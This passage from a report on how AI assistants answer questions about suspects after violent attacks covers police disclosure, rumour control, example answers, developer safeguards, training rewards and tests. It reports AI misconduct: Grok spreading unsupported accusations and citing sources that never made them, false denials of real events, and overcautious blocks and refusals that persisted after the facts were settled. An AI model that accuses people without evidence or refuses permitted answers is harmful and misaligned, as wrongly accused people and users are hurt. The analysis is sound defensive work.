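On 26 May 2025 a driver hit spectators at Liverpool football club's victory parade. Merseyside Police, which had dealt with the Southport stabbing ten months earlier, announced within two hours that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man, and soon added that it was not treating the incident as terrorism. After the stabbing, it had said only that the suspect was a 17-year-old from the village of Banks who was born in Cardiff. Speculation that the Liverpool driver was a migrant or asylum seeker had begun before the announcement, but no riots followed. According to Stockwell, 40% of the speculation came from inauthentic accounts that seemed to be chasing advertising revenue.

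Most observers praised the police for their quick statement, and Skopeliti (2025) collected approving comments in *Experts praise police for swift release of details about Liverpool crash suspect*. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) had concluded that the lack of facts about the Southport suspect "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025) reported that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute compared the two cases and judged that the quick statement had helped prevent unrest. They thought it also helped that councillors, emergency services and community leaders all gave the same account, because many people distrust the police.

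The comparison is suggestive, but the cases differ in too many ways for it to settle the matter. Three young girls died in Southport, while nobody died in Liverpool. The Southport suspect was a minor whose anonymity the law protected, while the Liverpool driver was an adult. Most importantly, the truth in Liverpool contradicted the story agitators wanted to tell. The driver was white British, which gave people who wanted to attack a mosque or an asylum hotel no pretext. We can't tell from this case what a quick statement would have done if the driver had been an asylum seeker.

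ASIS International's *False Information Online Stirs Up Tensions and Riots in UK* noted that the rumours about Southport continued after disclosure. But they had been spreading for three days before a judge let the press name the suspect, so this may be an argument for disclosing facts sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew a different lesson, that fast statements stop individual rumours but don't change the conditions that let misinformation spread.

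In August 2025 police leaders issued interim guidance for England and Wales. According to the College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025), forces should confirm a suspect's ethnicity or nationality in high-profile cases for reasons such as rising community tension, false rumours or strong public interest. Individual forces make the final decision (NPCC, *Police issue new national guidance for disclosing suspects details*). The Home Office decides whether to confirm immigration status.

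The guidance applies when prosecutors charge someone, which would have been too late for Southport. They announced the charge on 1 August, two days after the crowd attacked the mosque. The Liverpool police described their suspect long before any charge, so the guidance is narrower than the practice people had praised. An assistant's developer should expect that in many cases officials will still say nothing about the suspect's background on the first day.

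Critics object to disclosure itself. The family of one of the girls killed in Southport called ethnicity "completely irrelevant", according to Hyphen's *What you need to know about plans to disclose suspects’ ethnicity* (2025). In the Morning Star's *New police guidance to release suspects' ethnicity ‘inhumane’* (2025), anti-racism campaigners condemned the policy. Publishing a suspect's ethnicity can suggest that it explains the crime, and a true statement can inflame people as much as a false one. In July 2025, protests outside a hotel in Epping, near London, turned violent after police charged an asylum seeker living there with sexual offences. Also, if the police mostly disclose ethnicity when a suspect is white, people will learn to read their silence as a sign that he isn't.

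These objections are strong reasons for the police to be careful about what they release, but an assistant is in a different position. Once the police have published a suspect's ethnicity, refusing to confirm it to someone who asks would look like a cover-up and keep nothing secret. The assistant can still avoid volunteering it when the question is about something else, and it should follow the same practice whatever the ethnicity. It should also say who released the information. If a councillor repeats the police statement, that may persuade someone who distrusts the police, but it is not independent evidence.

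### Rumour control by telephone and text message

Cities ran services that checked rumours for the public before AI assistants existed. In 1967 Chicago opened a centre that residents could phone about rumours of racial violence. Staff checked with the police and other contacts, then told callers what they had found. The Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson set up to investigate the riots of that period, found that rumours had significantly aggravated tension in more than 65% of the disorders it studied. It recommended setting up such centres. Many other cities opened them.

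It is unclear whether the centres prevented any violence. Terry Ann Knopf, who examined them in *Rumors, Race and Riots* (1975), was sceptical. The centres could count their calls, but those counts don't show whether any caller would otherwise have joined a riot. Large riots also became less common after 1968 for many other reasons. And because city governments usually ran the centres, the people who most distrusted the authorities had the least reason to phone.

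The Sentinel Project, a Canadian charity, tried to deal with the problem of trust through Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?". It started the project in Kenya's Tana Delta after fighting between farmers and herders killed more than a hundred people in 2012 and 2013. Residents reported rumours by text message, by phone or to local volunteers. Staff asked people near the supposed event what had happened and sent the answer back to the area where the rumour was spreading. Most of the evidence for the project's effect is the charity's own accounts of rumours it calmed, without a similar district for comparison.

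A randomised trial in Zimbabwe provides better evidence for the general approach, though not on violence. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) varied when WhatsApp subscribers of a trusted local organisation received messages correcting rumours about COVID-19. The messages improved people's knowledge by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share who broke lockdown rules also appeared to fall by 30 percentage points, but this figure came from an indirect survey method that gives imprecise estimates.

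An assistant can answer far more people than a phone line in Chicago could, and much faster. But staff at services like that could send someone to look or call a person who was there. The assistant has to say when nobody has checked a claim in either way.

### Composing the answer

The research supports a fairly simple procedure for questions about a recent attack:

1. Confirm that the event happened. If a search finds nothing, say that it may be too recent, and do not deny it.
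2. Pass on any instructions from the emergency services to people nearby.
3. Say which claims about the culprit, group or motive nobody has confirmed, and who could confirm them.
4. If the user mentions a claim that is known to be false, say that it is false and give the true fact that replaces it.
5. Give the time of the latest information.
6. Say what to watch for, such as a police briefing or a court hearing.

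The order of the information can change. Someone who asks "Was it him?" should get the answer in the first sentence, because many people will read or share only that sentence. Someone who may be in danger should get the safety information first. Later in a crisis, the assistant can drop steps that no longer matter.

In an invented example, a man stabs several people at a market in the town of Harnby at two o'clock on a Saturday afternoon. Within half an hour, people post online that the attacker was Adam Karsh, a local teacher, and that he is a Muslim. A user asks an assistant, "Was it Adam Karsh?"

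At three o'clock, the police have confirmed the attack and an arrest but nothing about the suspect. A good answer would be:

> Nobody has confirmed that. Police have arrested a man over the stabbing at Harnby market, but they have not named him or given a motive. The posts I found that name Adam Karsh give no source. Police are asking people to keep away from Market Street. This is current as of 3 pm, and police plan to make a statement at 5 pm.

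The answer repeats Karsh's name because the user supplied it, but adds nothing that would help anyone find him, such as his school or photograph. It doesn't mention his religion, which the user didn't ask about. If the user had asked only who did it, the answer should have left out his name. In a public reply on a social network, it is better to write "the man named in this post", so that a search for Karsh doesn't turn up another page that connects him with the stabbing.

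By eight o'clock the police have said more, and the answer should change:

> No. Police said this evening that Adam Karsh is not the man they arrested and had nothing to do with the attack. The arrested man is 34 and comes from outside Harnby. Police have not named him or given a motive, and they are not looking for anyone else. Two people have died and five are in hospital. This is the position at 8 pm.

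The police know who they have in custody and have no obvious reason to lie about it, so this claim meets even a very high threshold for certainty. The answer also gives some of the missing information by describing the man they did arrest.

On Monday afternoon prosecutors charge a man called Peter Lorne with two murders:

> No, Adam Karsh was not involved. Prosecutors have charged another man, Peter Lorne, with two murders, and he is due in court tomorrow. He has not been convicted, and nobody has established a motive. The posts about Karsh began before police had released any details about the suspect.

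An assistant can go wrong in either direction at each stage:

| Time | A reckless answer | An over-cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | "Multiple reports identify the attacker as Adam Karsh, a local teacher." | "I can't discuss ongoing incidents." |
| Six hours | "Police deny that it was Karsh, but many people remain unconvinced." | "Karsh's involvement is still unconfirmed." |
| Two days | "No, Peter Lorne murdered them because he hated migrants." | "I can't name anyone connected with this case." |

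The first reckless answer relies on unnamed reports, as Grok's reply about Christi Hill did. The one at six hours is accurate, but it treats a crowd's suspicion as if it could rebut evidence. "Still unconfirmed" was a good answer at three o'clock, but by eight it leaves an innocent man under suspicion. The last reckless answer names the right suspect, but it treats a charge as a conviction and adds a motive that nobody has established.

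If the user presses for a guess at three o'clock, the assistant can decline to give odds on Karsh and point to the police statement due at five.

Questions about a group need particular care after a rumour about a person has been proved false. On Saturday evening another user asks whether the Harnby attacker was a Muslim. The accurate answer is that the claim began with posts about a man who was not involved, and that nobody has said anything reliable about the suspect's religion. An assistant that called the claim false to calm people could turn out to be wrong, because the police have cleared Karsh but have said nothing about the religion of Lorne, the man they arrested.

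## Building the behaviour into an assistant

A developer can control how an assistant responds during an event like the Harnby stabbing by blocking the subject, giving the model written instructions, supplying facts about the event, or training the model to behave differently. Blocking is the crudest method but also the fastest. It takes minutes to set up, whereas training takes months.

### Blocking the topic

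On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, wounding him and killing a man in the crowd. Meta then programmed its assistant, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the shooting. Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive at Meta, explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that the shooting had happened after the model was trained, so the company had the assistant give a generic reply that it couldn't provide information, rather than a wrong answer. Kaplan conceded that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. In a small number of cases Meta AI had still given wrong answers, sometimes asserting that the shooting had never happened.

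Kaplan called these errors hallucinations but did not explain how they got past the block. Some users probably worded their questions in ways the block did not recognise, so the questions reached a model that had no information about the shooting. A block does not improve the model behind it, so anyone whose question gets through still receives the answer the developer wanted to prevent.

There was a case for the block on the first evening, when accounts on X were naming the gunman as "Mark Violets" and using pictures of Marco Violi, an Italian sports journalist who was in Italy at the time. While the block worked, Meta AI could not repeat that accusation or correct it. By the next morning the FBI had identified the gunman as Thomas Crooks. From then on the block withheld a well-supported answer and protected nobody. Kaplan denied that political bias was involved, but understood why people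 might have thought so.

Google blocked a broader subject for much longer. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit the election questions its assistant would answer, and in 2024 it applied the limits country by country, citing "an abundance of caution". The assistant, by then called Gemini, replied that it couldn't help with elections and political figures and suggested Google Search. TechCrunch reported in March 2025, four months after the American election, that Gemini still declined many political questions. Gemini correctly answered WIRED's question about the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, so the limits have since loosened, but it is unclear how much of them remains.

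Gemini's refusal was better than Meta AI's because it suggested somewhere else to look. But an AI Overview in Google Search accused Hunter Kozak, so a user sent there may get the answer from another AI system.

Blocking works better for a narrow action that can't produce anything accurate. If an assistant refuses to "unmask" a shooting suspect in a photograph, or to sharpen the suspect's face, users lose nothing of value, because the software would have to invent the features. The assistant can still answer questions about the shooting.

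### Standing instructions

A developer can instead leave the subject open and give the model rules for handling it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes much of the text that Claude receives at the start of each conversation. In the version of 1 September, included in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic instructs Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without a search. If ChatGPT had followed such a rule on the morning of the Maduro raid, it would not have replied "That didn't happen". The rule doesn't help with a rumour that a search turns up, because the search result looks like verification.

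The same text forbids Claude to use a name that the person has not given, because a name Claude supplies "is a claim about who someone is". The rule seems to be about what to call people, since Anthropic's examples are names guessed from an email address, a username or a handle. The reason behind it would also be an excellent principle for accusations, but the rule applied literally to crimes would stop Claude from telling a user who killed Henry Nowak, even after the conviction. It also wouldn't have helped Christi Hill when users put her name in the question.

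Two other rules are relevant but don't solve the problem. If Claude can't verify a name or a fact, it should say so when it states it. This works for a doubtful date, but adding a caveat to an accusation doesn't stop Claude from making the accusation. Claude should also avoid speculating about people's motives "unless specifically asked", but people do ask about motives after an attack, so the rule doesn't prevent speculation then.

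Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) sets a stricter standard of evidence for a different danger. The 9 November version has a section on over-the-counter medicine for children, where a small error "can cause real harm". Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't, it should direct the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory. The section has all the parts of a good rule for attribution claims: a narrow trigger, a reason based on the harm an error can do, a way of checking, and something useful to say when the check fails. The main difference is that a medicine has a label, whereas on the first evening after an attack there may be no document that establishes who did it.

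Anthropic may have relevant rules that it doesn't publish. Willison (2026) questioned Claude about a feature missing from the published system prompt and concluded, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, that crucial portions remain unpublished. Claude described separate blocks for features such as web search and citations, where one would expect rules about sources. A model's description of its instructions is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume the published text is complete.

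OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes among the risks "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media may amplify, which describes Hill's case well. It also calls for more caution when an error could lead to real-world harm, and says that the assistant should search, hedge or explain that it can't give a confident answer. However, its fuller guidance on uncertainty describes the stakes mainly as consequences for the user, and a user who asks who was in the bodycam footage risks almost nothing.

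The 2025 document also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order suits accusations, but it doesn't show how much worse each answer is than the one before it, and the confidence threshold depends on those differences.

One of OpenAI's examples would work badly after an attack. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and in the approved answer the assistant mentions "reports suggesting" an interest, offers possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks a vaguer answer, which calls it all speculation, as a violation. This is good advice about a takeover, but Grok answered in much the same way about Hill, citing "public reports" and admitting that one officer was unidentified. A model that learns from the takeover example also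 needs one in which a person is accused.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which applies directly to questions that assume a rumour is true. A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. These ideas are broad enough to cover a wrongly accused person, but they don't specify how much evidence a model needs.

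OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the values as a way for models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether to state an accusation that is 93% likely to be true while a crowd is in the street is one of those difficult cases.

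In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution, a longer statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The constitution says Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also suggests that Claude treat a reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The harm figure in the threshold formula has to be an average over all those people.

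xAI began to publish Grok's instructions in May 2025. The version for replies on X then asked for extreme scepticism and no blind deference to "mainstream authority or media". A version from that July allowed politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated", without explaining what that meant. Distrust of the media is a poor safeguard on the first evening after an attack, when reporters at the scene may be the only people checking anything. Nor did it stop Grok from crediting the accusation against Michael Mallinson to three news organisations that had never made it.

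None of the rules described here ties the standard of evidence for an accusation to the risk that someone will act on it. A developer could add such a rule in a few sentences, and Anthropic's section on children's medicine is a possible model.

An instruction is easy to write and quick to change, and others can criticise it when the developer publishes it. But the experiments on stated thresholds showed that models apply a given number unevenly, so "be 98% sure" is a bad instruction. It is better to describe the evidence, for example by telling the model not to name a suspect on the strength of social media posts and to count reports that copy each other as one. Even then the model may not comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec, a public framework for model behaviour, as partly a target and not a claim that the company's models already follow it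 perfectly.

### Event notices

Unlike rules about evidence, an event notice gives the model facts. Anthropic's notice about two of its own models is a good example. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with American export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

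Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff at the end of May, so without a search it had no information about any of this. A user who asked about the suspension might have received a false denial from the company's own product. Anthropic therefore added a short paragraph to the model's instructions. Willison (2026) quoted it in August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

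The notice gives the four dates and a link to the company's statement. It explains that the events came after Claude's training, so the notice is Claude's only source for them. Claude should confirm the suspension plainly if asked, describe the export controls fairly without offering opinions, and look for newer information when it can search. Anthropic still had the notice in place on 9 November, more than four months after restoring access. This does no harm because the facts are settled, but a notice that still described a suspect as unnamed after four months would cause errors.

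This notice was easy to write because Anthropic knew what had happened to its own models and nobody was in danger. But Anthropic was describing a dispute in which it had an interest, and it sends users who want to know more to its own statement. A developer that writes notices about events it is involved in should also link to an independent account.

After the Harnby stabbing, a developer would have less to go on. A notice at three o'clock might read:

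> Police have confirmed that there was a stabbing at Harnby market at about 2 pm today and that they have arrested one man. They have not named him or given a motive. People are sharing names and claims about his religion on social media without a reliable source. Do not state or suggest who he is, what group he belongs to or why he did it unless a source with direct knowledge has established it. Answer all other questions normally. Search before answering. Review this notice at 5 pm. It expires at 3 pm on Monday.

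The notice doesn't contain Adam Karsh's name. If it did, the model might mention him to people who had never heard the rumour, and anyone who extracted the instructions would find his name on an official-looking list. Once the police clear Karsh at eight o'clock, the developer should add that he was not involved and instruct the assistant to say so only to users who mention him.

The instruction to search guards against the failure that probably caused ChatGPT's false denial about Maduro. The notice also tells the model that something has happened, so it no longer has to judge from its training data whether the event is plausible.

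A notice can also be wrong, and the error then affects every conversation on the subject. If a developer had written one from the Spanish government's statements in March 2004, its assistant would have blamed ETA for the Madrid train bombings in every answer about them. Each claim in a notice should therefore meet the same threshold the assistant applies, and a second person should check it. It is safer to list what is unknown than to add a fact that is only probable.

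A notice doesn't reach everyone who uses the model, either. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that updates to the instructions in its own apps do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A newspaper's chatbot or a customer service assistant that runs on the same model would receive no notice unless its operator added one. Developers could offer notices as a feed that operators can switch on, but the feed wouldn't reach people who download a model and run it themselves.

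### Rewarding honest confidence

Training affects all these products because it changes the model itself. It can change how the model treats evidence about future attacks, though it can't supply facts about them.

Many developers reward models in training the way most tests score them, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model has no reason to report its doubts. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give its confidence along with its answer and scored both. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

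1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns at four levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the model's real chance of being right is *p*, it earns the most by stating *p*, which gives it *p*² on average. It also gains nothing by choosing a worse answer and reporting low confidence in it, since *p*² falls as *p* does.

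In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the new reward improved it with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 points with the new reward.

For accusations, this reward is too weak near certainty, where errors in confidence matter most. The average loss from misstating one's confidence is the square of the error, so a model that states 98% when the truth is 93% loses 0.0025, the same as one that states 65% when the truth is 60%. Only the first mistake could lead the model to state an accusation it would otherwise have withheld. Another standard reward uses the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. It penalises the mistake near certainty about seven times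 as much as the one near 60%. But a single error at 100% confidence carries an infinite penalty, so a developer has to cap it.

A model also needs practice judging claims on the evidence available soon after an attack. A developer could reconstruct what was online at several points after past attacks, such as 7 p.m. on the day of the Southport stabbing, and ask the model how likely each circulating claim was to be true. The answers are now known, but they must not be in the model's training data, so the attacks have to be later than its knowledge cutoff or so obscure that the data doesn't cover them. Few attacks qualify, so the developer can add rumours about accidents, resignations and celebrity deaths, which spread in similar ways and are far more common.

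These rewards train the estimate, so they should take no account of how dangerous the moment is.

### Rewarding the useful safe answer

The model also has to learn what to write when it isn't sure enough of a claim to state it. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. With GPT-5 it adopted *safe-completion* training, which scores the model's answer instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method. One grader scores the answer's helpfulness, another scores its compliance with the safety policy, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can earn credit for helpfulness by offering a safe alternative to what the user asked for. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to match.

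Multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score suits the problem of accusations well. Suppose a user asks who carried out an attack, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1 on both measures (the scores here are invented). An answer that names an unconfirmed suspect might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a product of 0. "I can't discuss this" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a product of 0.1. An answer that withholds the name and explains what the police have established might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a product of 0.7, seven times that of the refusal. If every safe answer earned the same reward, training would not favour the more helpful one.

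OpenAI designed the method mainly for requests where the information is dangerous because it is accurate, as with some questions about chemicals. A grader for those cases can often judge the text alone. "The attacker was Adam Karsh" looks the same whether it is true or false, so a grader for accusations also has to see the evidence. It should judge by the evidence available at the time, not by what emerged later. Otherwise a model that named the right man from one anonymous post would get full marks for a lucky guess. There are too few past attacks for lucky and unlucky guesses to average out.

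### Training against a written rule

Developers can train a model to follow written rules. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and teaches the model the text of the rules. The model is first given sample questions with the relevant rules, and it reasons about how they apply before answering. A second model discards the answers that break the rules. The developer then removes the rules from the questions and trains the model on the remaining answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them. The researchers reported that this made models better at resisting attempts to trick them and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

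Training of this kind can teach a model the reason for a rule, which matters because no list of cases will cover every future attack. A model that has learned only "don't name suspects" will withhold the name of a convicted murderer, while one that has also learned the reason can work out that it no longer applies. But a model's reasoning can also make it too cautious, as one of the earlier quiz experiments showed, so the examples should include cases where the right conclusion is to answer plainly despite the danger.

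### Pairs that differ in one respect

Developers could write those cases in pairs that differ only in the danger or the evidence. This is a proposal whose effect is unknown for accusations after an attack, but a similar method has been used in simpler tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to change film reviews from positive to negative, or the reverse, with as few edits as possible. Programs trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, apparently because they had learned to rely on words that merely tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. Training on both versions largely corrected this.

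Suppose a fire has damaged a pub, and a user asks whether fans of a visiting football club started it. The table uses the thresholds given earlier for a claim about a group, 90% on a quiet day and 97% in a dangerous moment.

| Evidence that the fans did it | Fans have gone home, no threats | Crowd gathering outside the fans' hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous posts (30%) | Withhold | Withhold |
| A named witness and a preliminary fire report (93%) | State | Withhold |
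| Verified video and two confessions (99%) | State | State |

Only the danger changes across a row, and only the evidence changes down a column. The danger changes the answer in just one row. If a developer trained the model only on that row, it would learn to withhold the claim whenever a crowd appears. The other two rows teach it that weak evidence isn't enough even on a quiet day, and that strong evidence is enough even in a crisis. The developer can also reward the model for keeping its private estimate the same across each row, as it should.

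The pairs are harder to write than they look. A crowd outside a hotel may itself seem like evidence, since people usually gather for a reason, and a language model drafting the dangerous version may add a detail that makes the fans look guiltier. People should check each pair for such unintended evidence. They should also swap the two clubs, so that the assistant doesn't learn a lower standard for one set of supporters.

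### How the training could go wrong

The most predictable failure is that the model learns to react to a word. If "shooting" appears mostly in examples where the right answer is to withhold, the model may become evasive about a film's shooting schedule, a basketball player's shooting average or an assassination in 1963. A probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested made a similar mistake with "emergency". The developer can add pairs of examples that share the alarming word when only one is dangerous, and others in which the danger is real but the question sounds dull, such as "which hotel are the away fans in?"

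Hedging everything is harder to prevent, because a badly set reward can make it the best strategy. Suppose a right accusation scores 1, a wrong one scores −50 and withholding scores 0. Half of the training questions concern claims that are 99.5% likely to be true, and the other half concern claims that are 60% likely. A model that can distinguish the two kinds should state the strong claims, which score about 0.75 each on average. But a model early in training can't yet distinguish them. If it states everything, it loses more than 9 points per question on average, so it learns to withhold everything. It then gets no reward from the strong claims and may never learn to distinguish them from the weak ones.

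A developer can reduce this risk by training the estimate first and adding the heavy penalty afterwards. Training should also penalise the model for withholding well-supported claims, as *c* does in the threshold formula. Otherwise, the model will withhold them in use as if doing so did no harm.

Other training can have the opposite effect. OpenAI advertised a March 2026 update to one of its models as reducing unnecessary "dead ends" and caveats, and Anthropic instructs Claude to keep its disclaimers brief. Most users would welcome both. But a model rewarded for sounding less hesitant on every topic may drop "police have not named anyone" along with unnecessary caveats. A developer should therefore check the behaviour after each such update, even one unrelated to news.

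Finally, a model can learn to trust officials blindly, because official statements are the easiest evidence to label. If every training example treats a police statement as conclusive, the model will learn to do the same. Such a model would have accepted the first police description of George Floyd's death as a medical incident. The training set needs some cases in which officials were wrong and others in which they were right and the crowd was wrong, with enough detail to show who was in a position to know.

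## Testing for too little caution and too much

A developer who has trained an assistant to withhold doubtful accusations still has to check that it withholds the right ones. The assistant can become more dangerous even as the two obvious measures, how often it refuses and how often it answers correctly, improve.

That seems to have happened between 2024 and 2025, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time and repeated the false claim 18% of the time. A year later they always answered, but they repeated the claim nearly twice as often, 35% of the time. The share of responses that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

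Adding the two failures together hides which one occurred. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40%, which combined false claims with non-responses. A chatbot that declined to answer 40% of the questions would have had the same score as one that repeated false claims in response to 40% of them.

A high refusal rate does not show that a model refuses the right requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless requests and on attempts to elicit hateful or otherwise harmful text. How often a model refused harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with how often it produced harmful text (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless requests in one test and still produced harmful text for 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B failed less than 1% of the time on both.

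### Four groups of questions

A better test varies the danger and the evidence separately. A question is *dangerous* if escalation risk is well above normal, and *calm* otherwise. A claim is *settled* if the evidence for or against it meets even the strictest threshold. In the example below, an *unsettled* claim is 93% likely to be true, which is enough for a calm question with a 90% threshold but not for a dangerous one. The assistant should therefore withhold judgment in only one of the four groups, dangerous questions about unsettled claims. The test should also include separate questions about claims with weak evidence, which the assistant should never state as fact.

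The table shows invented results for two assistants, with 100 questions in each group.

| Group | Should withhold | Assistant A withheld | Assistant B withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, unsettled | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Dangerous, settled | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| Calm, unsettled | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Calm, settled | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Assistant B withheld 97 answers, close to the ideal 100, but an assistant that withheld about a quarter of its answers at random would also come close. B made 363 correct decisions out of 400, and A made only 296. In that score, an unsupported accusation in front of an angry crowd counts as no worse than needless caution about an old pub fire.

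We can weigh the errors using the values from the threshold formula, which were b = 1, h = 200 and c = 1 for an attacker's name. Stating a name that is 93% likely to be right loses 13.07 units on average, whereas withholding it loses 1, so stating it is 12.07 units worse. Withholding a settled name is 2 units worse than stating it, because the user loses a correct answer and the silence does some harm. The next table applies these values to the two dangerous groups.

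| Claim | Stating an unsettled claim | Withholding a settled claim | Total cost, A | Total cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name (h = 200, c = 1) | 12.07 | 2 | 241 | 251 |
| Group or motive (h = 200, c = 5) | 8.07 | 6 | 441 | 191 |
| Name, with a crowd already out (h = 500, c = 1) | 33.07 | 2 | 451 | 671 |

B is much better for claims about a group or motive, and A is better once a crowd has gathered. For names at ordinary crisis levels, the two are nearly tied. A made ten fewer unsupported accusations but withheld 55 more settled facts, so it is better only if one unsupported accusation does more than 5.5 times the harm of one needless withholding. A developer can't say which assistant is safer without deciding how to weigh the two errors.

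A hundred questions on names are also too few to tell the two apart. The gap between 90 and 80 could reflect a true difference of between about zero and twenty points. A thousand questions would narrow the margin to about three points either way.

The pattern of errors is useful even without weighting them by how bad they are. Assistant A withheld 60 settled claims when there was danger and only four when there wasn't, so it is reacting to the danger and neglecting the evidence. It needs more training examples in which a plain answer is right despite the danger. Assistant B's main fault is its 20 unsupported accusations, perhaps because it overestimates the evidence, so it needs better calibration.

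Graders also have to distinguish withholding from refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale: direct answer (1), partial refusal that may offer a useful alternative (2), flat refusal (3), refusal that cites policy (4) and complete shutdown (5). The best answer is a 1 when the question is settled, but a 2 when it is dangerous and unsettled, because a 2 leaves out the name and explains what is known. Graders should record false denials separately, since an answer like "that didn't happen" contains no refusal and so has no step on the scale.

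### Building the questions

Hour-by-hour replays of real events, which help train the model's estimates, also make the most realistic test questions, as long as the test uses different events. For example, the answer to "Was the Southport attacker Ali al-Shakati?" was unsettled at seven on the first evening. By one o'clock the next afternoon, the police had announced that the name was wrong, so the correct answer was a plain no. Asking the question at both times tests for too little caution and too much.

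To replay an event, the developer needs a copy of the web saved at each hour and a search tool that returns nothing from later. A test that hands the model the articles can't catch a failure to search, which was probably ChatGPT's mistake about the Maduro raid. The developer should start saving pages while the event is unfolding. When Wack and Warren went back in August 2026 to posts that users had questioned in January and February, 11.5% were no longer available.

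The wording of the questions should vary too. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard tests each false claim with three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and one worded to evade the chatbot's safeguards. For an attack, these might be "Who did it?", "Why did Karsh do it?" and "Write a post exposing Karsh as the killer". Questions that assume the rumour is true are essential, because some assistants handled false assumptions badly in the test by Suzgun and colleagues.

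A user who keeps pushing is harder to simulate with a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in which another model plays a user with a set persona, goal and tactics. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a test of accusations, the grader should count a name given in the tenth reply as much as one given in the first. If an assistant has a 3% chance of giving in each time a user pushes, about 26% of users who push ten times will get a name.

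Readers may see a public reply on a social network without the conversation around it, so graders should check that it makes sense alone and leaves out the name of anyone wrongly accused. The developer should therefore test the assistant on the same questions in both single public replies and private chats.

### Testing for political evenness

A developer can test whether the assistant favours one side by describing the same attack twice, with the suspect's and victims' groups swapped. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this with countries in legally equivalent conflicts. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs. A larger Qwen model did so in 14.2%, and the other models in at most 2.8%. An assistant with this fault might call an attack by one group a rumour but accept the same evidence of an attack by another.

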